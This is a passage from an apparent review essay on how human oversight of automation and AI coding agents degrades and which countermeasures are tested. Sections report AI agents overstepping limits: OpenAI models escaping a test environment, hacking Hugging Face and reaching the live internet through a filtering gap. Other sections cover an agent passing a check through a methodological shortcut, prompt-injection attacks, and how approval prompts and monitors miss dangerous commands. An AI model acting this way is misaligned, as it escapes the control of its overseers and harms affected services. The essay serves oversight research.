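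Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. This was a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The AI was off in all these examinations, so the doctors could not have been treating the lack of an alert as a sign that the bowel was clear.

The doctors may have picked up a habit of searching less thoroughly and carried it over to examinations without the AI. Lost skill is another possible explanation, but three months is a short time for skill to fade in doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the gauge experiment, poor monitoring also partly continued after the automation was removed, although people could hardly have lost much skill in one session.

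The patients or the workload may also have changed, since the researchers did not randomly assign examinations to the periods before and after the AI was introduced. Even with the AI on, doctors in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it earlier. Either the AI made up for only part of a real decline in the doctors' performance, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

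The researchers could detect the drop only because the clinics kept doing some colonoscopies without AI. A clinic that used AI for every patient would have no unassisted examinations to compare, and might not discover that its doctors had become worse at finding adenomas until the AI was unavailable.

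## People who approve the actions of AI agents

Someone who approves an AI agent's actions may see only a line of text describing what the agent is about to do, whereas a doctor who uses AI during a colonoscopy still watches the video. Most research on these approvals is about programming, where agents are most common.

When a developer describes a task to Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, its language model proposes an action, such as running a command that deletes a folder. Unless a rule already allows the action, the program stops and shows a permission prompt. The developer can approve the action, refuse it, or tell the program not to ask again about similar actions. If the developer approves, the agent carries out the action, reads the result and proposes another. A busy developer may answer hundreds of prompts in a day.

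Code review happens after the agent has gathered its changes into a *pull request*, a proposal to add them to a shared program. A reviewer reads the changes, comments on particular lines, and either approves the proposal or asks for corrections. Reviewers have more time than someone answering an approval prompt, but they must judge a whole piece of work at once.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. An approval prompt for that action would show a command for deleting branches, which is what the user expected to see. Overseers therefore have to notice what a command would affect as well as whether it looks strange.

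### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of how often people stop a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command.

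Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, a feature in which a language model checks actions in place of the user. It blocked 89% of them. The published counts are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A person is a weak backup for an automated check if both tend to miss the same things. Adding the testers' decisions to auto mode's would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They blocked six, probably because some of those commands were harder for anyone to recognize as dangerous.

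Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could a difference in who reached 50 prompts, since testers who approved everything without reading would have got through prompts faster.

Even if the whole decline is real, it explains only a small part of the failure. Testers missed about 83% of the commands early in a session and 95% later, so about seven in eight late misses would have happened without any decline. A long run of harmless prompts in that session can't explain the early misses. Some testers may have brought careless habits from earlier work with agents, in which case past success caused more of the misses than the decline suggests. Others may not have understood the command,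 or may not have cared what happened to a test environment. A second group of testers, warned about dangerous commands, would have helped to separate these explanations, but Anthropic does not report one.

The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had none of their own code at stake, which probably made them less careful than a developer working on a real project. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and the planted command was easier to recognize than a deletion that closely resembles what the user asked for.

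Anthropic published the study a week before it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, and used the results to justify the change. The makers of Cursor, another coding tool, were also introducing an automated replacement for human review when Gomes and McPeak argued, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Both companies gain if customers let agents work for longer without stopping. That is a good reason to want an independent replication, but the gap between 143 and 937 is too large to dismiss. The 89% figure is harder to interpret, because a check that blocked every command would score 100%, and Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands auto mode or the testers blocked in this study.

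Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each one. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% included a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This shows that some serious mistakes get past manual approval outside the laboratory. But flagged sessions are not typical, and users choose their own mode, so the people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

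### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic infers that many of them click without reading. The approval rate alone is not enough to establish this. If two in every 1,000 prompts were dangerous, an overseer who refused only those two would approve 99.8% of prompts, and one who never read them would approve 100%. Real users refuse 3%, more than either of these overseers, presumably often because they want the agent to do something else rather than because they have spotted a danger.

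Users are much more selective when the agent presents a plan for approval before starting work, and they reject 39% of plans. This is better evidence than the 97%, because it shows that users of this tool do not simply approve whatever appears. A plan is easier to judge than a line of commands because it is written in ordinary language and concerns the result the developer wants. Plans also appear less often. But users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not show that people are good at spotting dangerous plans.

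Reading the plan closely also protects the user only if the agent follows it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, so they are hard to give up before they fail. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that using agents weakens the skills overseers need. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and does not measure how quickly this happens.

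By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without an approval prompt. A narrow rule, such as one that allows only a tool for tidying code layout, can help overseers by reducing routine prompts and leaving them more attention for the rest. But by Anthropic's count, 5% of the rules allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. Rules of the second kind are almost as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files or run other commands.

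The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A lapse of attention is temporary, but a developer who writes an approval rule in a moment of impatience may still be working under it a year later, on a different project with more at stake.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), experienced users relied on manual approval less often than new users but interrupted the agent more often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of the agent's turns that users interrupted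 rose from about 5% to about 9%.

Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The experienced users' approach is reasonable when an agent's mistakes develop slowly, such as when it spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, but it is much less useful against a command that deletes a database in a second.

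The rise in interruptions also does not show that experienced users are more watchful. Users who have stopped approving each step no longer get prompts they can refuse, so interrupting is the main way left to object. To find out whether these users oversee the agent better, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions it attempted and how many the users stopped in time.

Trust may not be the only reason that experienced users manually approve fewer actions. Claude Code asks for approval by default, and Anthropic points out that some users may be changing the settings to suit their preferences as they learn the tool. People who dislike working with an agent are also unlikely to reach 750 sessions, so those who do may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

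Anthropic also suggests that users give its models less freedom than the models can handle. Its evidence comes partly from tests of how difficult a task a model can complete. An agent that can complete a five-hour task may still do something harmful while doing it, so success on hard tasks is not enough to show that less supervision is safe.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

Code reviews leave a public record, so researchers can follow the same reviewers over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in fairly popular open-source projects. These reviewers wrote a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The researchers split each person's reviews into an early half and a late half.

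| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, early and late halves | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Asked for changes, first and last tenths | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines per review, first and last tenths | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median hours from proposal to review, early and late halves | 3.9 | 13.5 |

Approval rates are low in both halves because many reviews contain only comments. About half of the reviewers became more likely to approve, 28% became less likely, and the rest did not change.

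Yu and colleagues tested whether reviewers were becoming more lenient with everyone by comparing agents' pull requests with human-written ones in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' pull requests and 37.8% of the human ones. By June, their approval rate was about ten percentage points higher for agents than for humans. General leniency would have raised both rates, so it does not explain the change well.

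The obvious alternative explanation for the rise in approvals is that the agents got better. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and better code deserves more approvals. The comparison with human-written code is not evidence against this, because the updates applied only to the agents. Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the agents' code, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the code improved.

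They offer two arguments for habituation, meaning that reviewers got used to the agents and looked less closely. The first is that a reviewer's approval rate was more closely related to the number of agent proposals they had reviewed than to the date. If updates to the agents were responsible, the date should matter more. But the number of reviews and the date are hard to separate, because a reviewer's total rises over time. Reviewers who work with an agent for months may also learn to give it clearer instructions, which would improve its code.

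The other argument relies on comments, which are a poor measure of inspection. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to comment less, and the researchers think that people who had only learned to trust the agent would approve more but inspect just as closely. But a reviewer who reads every line of a flawless proposal has nothing to write. If agents make fewer mistakes, approvals should go up and comments should go down, even when reviewers are as careful as before.

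The longer delays are also ambiguous, because reviewers may have had a backlog or left the agents' routine proposals until last. *Habituation at the Gate* is therefore good evidence that people changed how they treated agents' code, but weak evidence that the change was a mistake. Researchers could get stronger evidence by tracing bugs back to the reviews where people missed them, or by planting the same faults in early and late proposals.

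### Checks that miss the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a coding agent's work. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each completed six short programming tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it contained a fault that made the supplied tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a "silent" fault that the tests did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

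Participants fixed the silent fault in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that their code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They were not idle. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. The researchers traced how far that checking got:

| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
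| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognized the fault in that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed a fault without going through these stages. In one task, a program had to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. A participant had to try a charge with an equal refund and notice that the balance was not zero.

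These results suggest another possible reason for the low starting rate in Anthropic's study, which is that an overseer can pay attention and still not know what to look for. Among participants who called themselves beginners, 17% of silent faults were fixed, compared with 57% among advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. If lack of knowledge is the problem, rest or fewer prompts will help only a little.

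A single success also seems to have been enough to restore participants' trust after an obvious failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. However, only six people contributed to the lower figure, and some tasks were much harder than others, with success rates ranging from 8% to 75%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, though they still call it suggestive. Across all tasks, participants did no better after an obvious failure (40%) than before one (39%), which does not fit a simple first-failure effect.

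Seeing their own results may have helped participants more. After the first three tasks, they learned how they had done, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they were better at recognizing what they found. Practice could account for some of the improvement, and one participant admitted suspecting a trap.

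Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom described checking less on purpose. One had checked a system's work at first, then decided that it was doing well and could work unchecked. Others said they checked important work but not minor tasks, which is broadly consistent with the argument for rational monitoring. But some noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking. One realized it when an AI cited an article that did not exist. People can therefore check less by choice in one task and without noticing in another, and an approval log would look the same in both cases.

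### An agent that passed for the wrong reason

An agent can also produce an acceptable result by an unacceptable method. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all.

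That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The scientists believed the agent had succeeded until they reviewed its steps and found the shortcut. A laboratory that checked only final answers would have added this run to the agent's clean record, even though the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer for a less typical fly.

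Reviewing an agent's steps takes a lot of work. Passi and Singh describe another system, in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words. Few users would read that much to check a short answer, and even fewer would do so after the system had already given them 99 good answers.

Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice. Their fieldwork supports the point about noticing failures better than the point about complacency. The scientists they observed, whose job was to test agents, had good reason to be suspicious, but they still missed failures in the output at first.

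They also warn of oversight that exists only in name. A company can give someone a pause button without giving them the time, knowledge or authority to use it well. If the agent then does harm, that person takes the blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing. This warning helps correct studies that measure only the person at the screen. Uber's operator in Tempe was looking at her phone, but the company had stopped assigning a second operator to the car and rarely reviewed the videos of its operators.

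### The case against human approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, said in an interview that people asked to approve agents' actions again and again will do a good job, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). He would reserve human approval for the few decisions that really need it.

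Brandwine calls this normalization of deviance and compares it to a hospital emergency department. A new nurse runs to every alarm, but after enough false ones the nurse stops responding, and eventually a patient comes to harm. The comparison suits permission prompts well, but it describes people ignoring an unreliable alarm rather than trusting a reliable machine. Permission prompts appear before nearly every action, dangerous or not, so people may learn to ignore them even if they don't much trust the agent. That would help explain why users who approve commands without scrutiny still argue with plans.

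Amazon's alternative is to limit what each agent can do and hold the person who deployed it responsible for the results, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. Each agent has its own identity, so the logs show whether a person acted directly or an agent acted on their behalf. Brandwine concedes that none of the limits is foolproof.

He gave no measurements in either account, and Amazon, like Anthropic, has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. His description of the decline matches the drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers, but not their starting point, since they did poorly from the beginning. Holding someone responsible afterwards may encourage them to deploy agents more carefully, but it doesn't stop a harmful command that is already running. It also risks making them a scapegoat, as Passi and Singh describe, unless they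 had real control over what the agent could do.

### No attack so far

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI companies and their customers in a December 2025 essay. His main concern is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read, and the agent may follow them instead of the user's. Rehberger argues that organizations keep trusting agents with this weakness because they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommends the essay and asks whether anyone will care about the weakness before it causes a large, well-publicized loss.

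The statistics of clean records support Rehberger's point. The rule of three assumes that conditions stay the same, but attackers choose when and whom to attack. A year without an attack may only mean that they had easier targets. As companies give agents access to payments and private files, the agents become more valuable targets, so a year without an attack becomes weaker evidence that the next will be safe.

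A company can learn much more by attacking its own system. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on several AI models for Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. About 6% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running with the comparable feature in OpenAI's coding tool, which OpenAI has since updated.

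If the 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate against each Claude model below about 0.4%. If repeating a scenario added no information, the effective number of attempts would be 72, and the limit would be about 4%. The attacks had also been developed against an older Claude model, and a determined attacker would tailor them to the current one. Even so, confidence based on these tests is quite different from confidence based on a year without incidents, and Rehberger's criticism applies to companies that have only the latter.

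### Does Vaughan's account fit?

"Normalization of deviance" has become a popular phrase, but people use it for several different things. To show that a company has gone through Vaughan's cycle with AI agents, a critic would need to find a written standard, an anomaly that violated it and a documented decision to relax the standard.

| Case | Written standard | Anomaly | Documented relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
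| Users who write broad allow-rules | The product's default, not their own rule | Usually none | Yes, in a settings file |
| Anthropic's new default | Approval before running commands | Harmful actions in its incident log | Yes, with test results |
| The fruit-fly laboratory | An average for every fly | One fly stood in for the group | No |
| OpenAI in September 2026 | No live internet access in training | An agent reached the internet | No, it paused training |

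Users who write broad rules have relaxed a safeguard, and their settings files record the change. But they seldom do this because they have decided to tolerate a warning sign. Most are probably saving time or trusting a tool that has worked well. Some may be complacent, and others are delegating sensibly.

Anthropic's change of default comes closer to Vaughan's cycle. The company saw that people were not using a safeguard properly and officially stopped requiring it for most work, which a critic could describe as changing the rule to match bad practice. Anthropic did have a reason for the change besides the lack of a disaster, because the check that replaced the prompts did better in the company's tests. NASA had no comparable evidence when it decided to keep flying after STS-112. Anthropic also still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The worry would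 be stronger if it later accepted a growing number of misses by auto mode because earlier ones had done little harm.

The fruit-fly laboratory avoided normalizing the agent's shortcut by counting it as a failure, although it had done no damage. The lead researcher called the agent's result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". NASA's engineers, by contrast, treated a safe landing as evidence that the damage from foam and to O-rings was acceptable.

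Normalization of deviance remains unproven in the wider industry. Vaughan could trace NASA's changing standard through memos and review documents that a presidential commission had made public, but most decisions about deploying agents are private. Rehberger's argument gives good reasons to look for a similar history inside these companies. However, the fact that a company sells a product with a known weakness does not show how the people responsible came to accept the risk.

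### OpenAI's pauses

The best-documented counterexample comes from OpenAI. On September 20, 2026, one of its agents was doing a training task in which it was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. It used a gap in the filtering of internet addresses to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run, and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The agent had broken an assumption in OpenAI's *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to run. OpenAI's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), explains that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

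*接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026) reports that the incident did little harm and that OpenAI considered it less serious than its earlier ones. That makes the pause stronger evidence against normalization. Lawrence Mulloy's procedure for the shuttle's O-rings was to check whether new damage was worse than the damage on earlier safe flights, and OpenAI could have continued training under the same test.

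The details are less reassuring about OpenAI's ability to stop an agent. Its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown system had failed. The overseers were paying attention, so closer watching would not have saved much of that time.

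OpenAI was also under heavy pressure. In July its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading AI company had publicly slowed a model over cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI's later improvements did not prevent the September escape (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). It announced the second pause just hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*), and lawmakers were already calling for a slowdown. A company might well pause training under such pressure even if its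 own staff had come to see these escapes as normal.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on July 20, 2026, describes an earlier case. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model built for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests before it publicly acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's own account, and a company is more likely to publish the warnings it acted on than the ones it did not.

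OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge. Repeated pauses could mean that the standard is holding, or they could become a routine in which each escape leads to a short delay and a slightly looser rule. According to Condon, OpenAI said in September that it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, which suggests a stricter rule. But OpenAI stopped work only about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and NASA was also strict in the first years after Challenger.

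## Countermeasures that have been tested

People have proposed many ways to keep overseers alert, but researchers have tested only some of them by comparing how many failures people catch with and without the remedy, usually in sessions of an hour or two.

| Best evidence so far | Countermeasures |
|---|---|
| Controlled experiments on errors | Training and reminders, a second crew member, accountability, failures during training, periodic manual control, planted test items, approval screens that show consequences |
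| Experiments on time and preference | Checkpoints during a task, structured plans |
| Tests mostly run or paid for by the seller | Automated checks in place of permission prompts |
| Case histories and before-and-after comparisons | Independent technical authority, fixed limits, high-reliability practices |
| Simulation | Sending fewer actions to a reviewer |
| None yet | Reviewer rotation, streak audits |

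### Warnings, partners and accountability

The easiest remedy is to tell people that the automation can fail. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flight task. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. She told these students that the aid could miss events or give bad advice, but their other instruments were always right.

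The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, and students without it missed 0.2. On six other events the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.9 times on average. They underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so a more accurate idea of its reliability would not have made them more careful. The experiment can't show how much the warning helped, because every student with the aid received it.

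In her next study, published in 2000, Skitka and three colleagues tested training, reminders to verify the aid's advice, and a second crew member. They reported that training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss events that the aid had not announced. Pairs did no better than people working alone. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is true but slightly harsher than this result, since training did make people less likely to follow wrong advice.

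Adding a second operator may not help, because the two may count on each other or rely on the same automated aid. But a second operator can still object when the driver watches a phone, as one might have done in Uber's test car.

Accountability looks more promising. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Those who were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance missed fewer events and followed bad advice less often. But the researchers had also told these students which part of the job mattered, and that might explain the improvement instead. In the gauge experiment, the instructions had emphasized the two tasks that people still did by hand. An employer might get the same benefit by changing priorities without holding anyone accountable, but either way people would have to take the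 extra attention from some other task.

### Failures in training and turns by hand

Letting people experience an automated aid's failures during training seems to reduce complacency more than warning them that it can fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some of their 24 participants to wrong diagnoses from an aid during training, and only told the others that the aid could be wrong. The first group later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly. They still did not check everything needed to confirm the advice, and the training did not reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis.

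The benefit may also be limited to the kinds of failure people have experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied another 24 people. During training, some used an aid that sometimes failed to raise an alarm, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the failures were better at watching for missed alarms, but they were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses and no less likely to follow wrong ones. With such small groups, the researchers could have overlooked a modest benefit. Still, trainers would be wise to include every kind of failure that matters.

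In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a reliable aid before it failed. Failures affected people's later behavior more than periods of reliable operation did. This is encouraging for training, and it is some evidence against the idea that a lengthening record without failures is the main cause of complacency. None of these experiments shows whether the effect of experiencing a failure lasts for years, though a pilot might go that long without a real one.

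Having people do the task by hand for a while also helps. In a 1996 study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people did a version of the gauge task for three half-hour sessions. Everyone was poor at catching the automation's failures for the first 40 minutes. One group then monitored the engine gauges by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only those who had been monitoring badly did this. After the automation came back on, both groups caught significantly more of its failures than people who had used it throughout.

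It is unclear how long this improvement lasts beyond the session. But working by hand also preserves the skills that Bainbridge worried about, and it gives an organization a baseline, as the unassisted colonoscopies did in Poland. The bookkeeper could enter invoices herself one morning a month. Working by hand is much less practical for someone overseeing an AI agent that writes more code in an hour than a person could in a week.

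### Planted test items

Airports can measure screeners' attention without waiting for a real bomb by using software that adds a false image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. Whether screeners flag the image or miss it, they then learn that it was a test. Supervisors can use the results to estimate each screener's detection rate.

Test items may also improve detection, because they make the thing people are looking for less rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. In a 2007 paper, they found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep searching well when targets became rare again. These were laboratory searches, so they don't show how many more real weapons the airport system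 finds.

An organization needs a surprisingly large number of test items. If the true detection rate is p and the acceptable margin is m, the number needed for 95% confidence is about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m².

For a reviewer who catches about half of the planted items, estimating the catch rate to within ten percentage points requires 96 items, and to within five requires 384. If a developer answers 200 permission prompts a day and one in 100 is a test, reaching 96 tests would take 48 working days, and the developer's attention could change in that time. Measuring a change between two periods to within ten points would require about 192 tests in each period.

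Pooling results from twenty reviewers with five tests each gives a reasonable estimate for the team, although the average could hide one person who approves everything.

When reviewers have found no harm, their detection rate on planted items can be used to correct the upper bound on how often harmful actions occur. Suppose reviewers pass 10,000 actions without finding any harm, and catch 48 of 96 planted items. Their detection rate is probably between 40% and 60%. Using the lower figure, the upper bound is 3/(0.4 × 10,000), or 0.075%. It would be 0.03% if reviewers caught every harmful action.

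This correction depends on the quality of the planted items. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that inserted 100 errors into scientific papers. The first errors were basic, and the models found them too easily for the test to distinguish good reviewers from bad ones. Creating harder errors required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a paper's main measure was calculated. For an AI agent, a basic planted error would be a command that wipes a disk, and a harder one would be a routine command aimed at the wrong server.

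In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

### An authority outside the schedule

At NASA, people who noticed problems often couldn't stop a launch, so better attention would not have been enough. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected the agency's vigilance after the accident to fade "inevitably" with time. It therefore wanted a technical authority, independent of anyone responsible for schedule or cost, to control engineering standards and all waivers of them, so that managers who needed a launch could not relax the standards themselves.

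NASA had set up such an authority under its chief engineer by 2005. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, soon replaced it with a broader arrangement that gave engineering, safety and medical officials their own line of appeal, separate from program managers. An important test came in June 2006, before the second flight since Columbia, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching because foam might come off another part of the tank. Griffin overruled them. They put their objections on record but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle.

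The flight went well. The process was clearly better than the one before Challenger, because the person who made the decision had heard the objections. But the authority had become an adviser that a manager could overrule, which was less than the board had asked for. The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another loss. By the rule of three, that excludes only loss rates above about 14%, so the record can't show whether the new arrangement made flights safer.

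The board also wanted NASA to adjust its standards only through a rigorous process driven by safety. One way to do this is to set a limit that engineers can loosen only after new analysis, however clean the record. NASA could have ruled, for example, that any O-ring erosion deeper than the predicted maximum of 0.090 inches would stop flights until engineers had a better prediction. That rule would have grounded the shuttle in June 1985, when Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint and found 0.171 inches of erosion.

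This example would have been harder to write in 1984, without hindsight. The manager who imposed NASA's launch constraint also waived it, so someone outside the program needs to enforce a limit. People can also learn to ignore limits when one is impossible to meet, such as the rule against debris, which would have grounded the shuttle after its first flight. No controlled study has compared organizations that use fixed limits with similar ones that don't.

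### High-reliability organizations

The board urged NASA to copy *high-reliability organizations*, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. They found common habits, such as having people back each other up, letting whoever knows most make urgent decisions, and encouraging staff to report mistakes.

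These studies have the opposite selection problem from accident investigations, because the researchers chose organizations with good records and then looked for good habits. They did not compare them with organizations that had the same habits but bad records, so they could not show that the habits prevented accidents.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the idea in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He chose the American nuclear arsenal, which looked like a success because it had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, and found many close calls. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin set off the wrong alarm there, and pilots of nuclear-armed aircraft prepared to take off before an officer stopped them.

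Sagan argued that organizations learn poorly from such events because their leaders have reasons to hide them or explain them away. He added that backups can make a system more complicated and lead people to rely on each other too much, which fits the result that pairs do no better than individuals. His cases show that a good record can hide serious danger, but the Berkeley group's habits may still be useful, since the arsenal might have had more close calls without them.

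Hospitals have since tried to adopt these habits. A 2019 evidence review for the US Department of Veterans Affairs found that some long programs were followed by fewer serious safety events, but it rated the strength of the evidence as low. Hospitals usually start such programs when things are going badly, so some improvement would be likely even without them.

### Fewer and weightier approvals

Many companies want people to approve fewer of an AI agent's actions and review those more carefully. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a human reviewer. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes blocking some actions, allowing low-risk ones automatically and asking a person about the rest, based on whether an action is reversible and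 how much damage it could do. Both proposals are sensible, but neither source tests whether they help people catch dangerous actions more often.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated the effect of sending more actions to a reviewer who tires. In one version, the reviewer made no mistakes for the first 25 reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each additional review until reliability reached 20%. When the reviewer saw all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer saw 64% of the actions and software allowed the rest, 42% of the dangerous ones got through.

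Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumption about fatigue. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh. Cutting the number of prompts can at best restore a reviewer's early detection rate, which was only about 17% among Anthropic's testers.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied when an agent should ask users to check its work. An agent that goes wrong on the third of 30 steps wastes the other 27 if the user looks only at the end, but approving every step is tedious. Their model places checkpoints where they minimize the expected total time, including the time to find and repair mistakes. In a trial with 48 people, 39 preferred these checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The trial shows that several checks can be better than one, but it did not compare several with dozens. The agents also made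 mistakes for users to repair, so the trial provides little evidence about attention to an agent that almost never fails.

### Approval by consequence

Reviewers who receive fewer approval requests still need to understand each one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 cases, including some of those 80, the prompt had not given the user enough information. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script.

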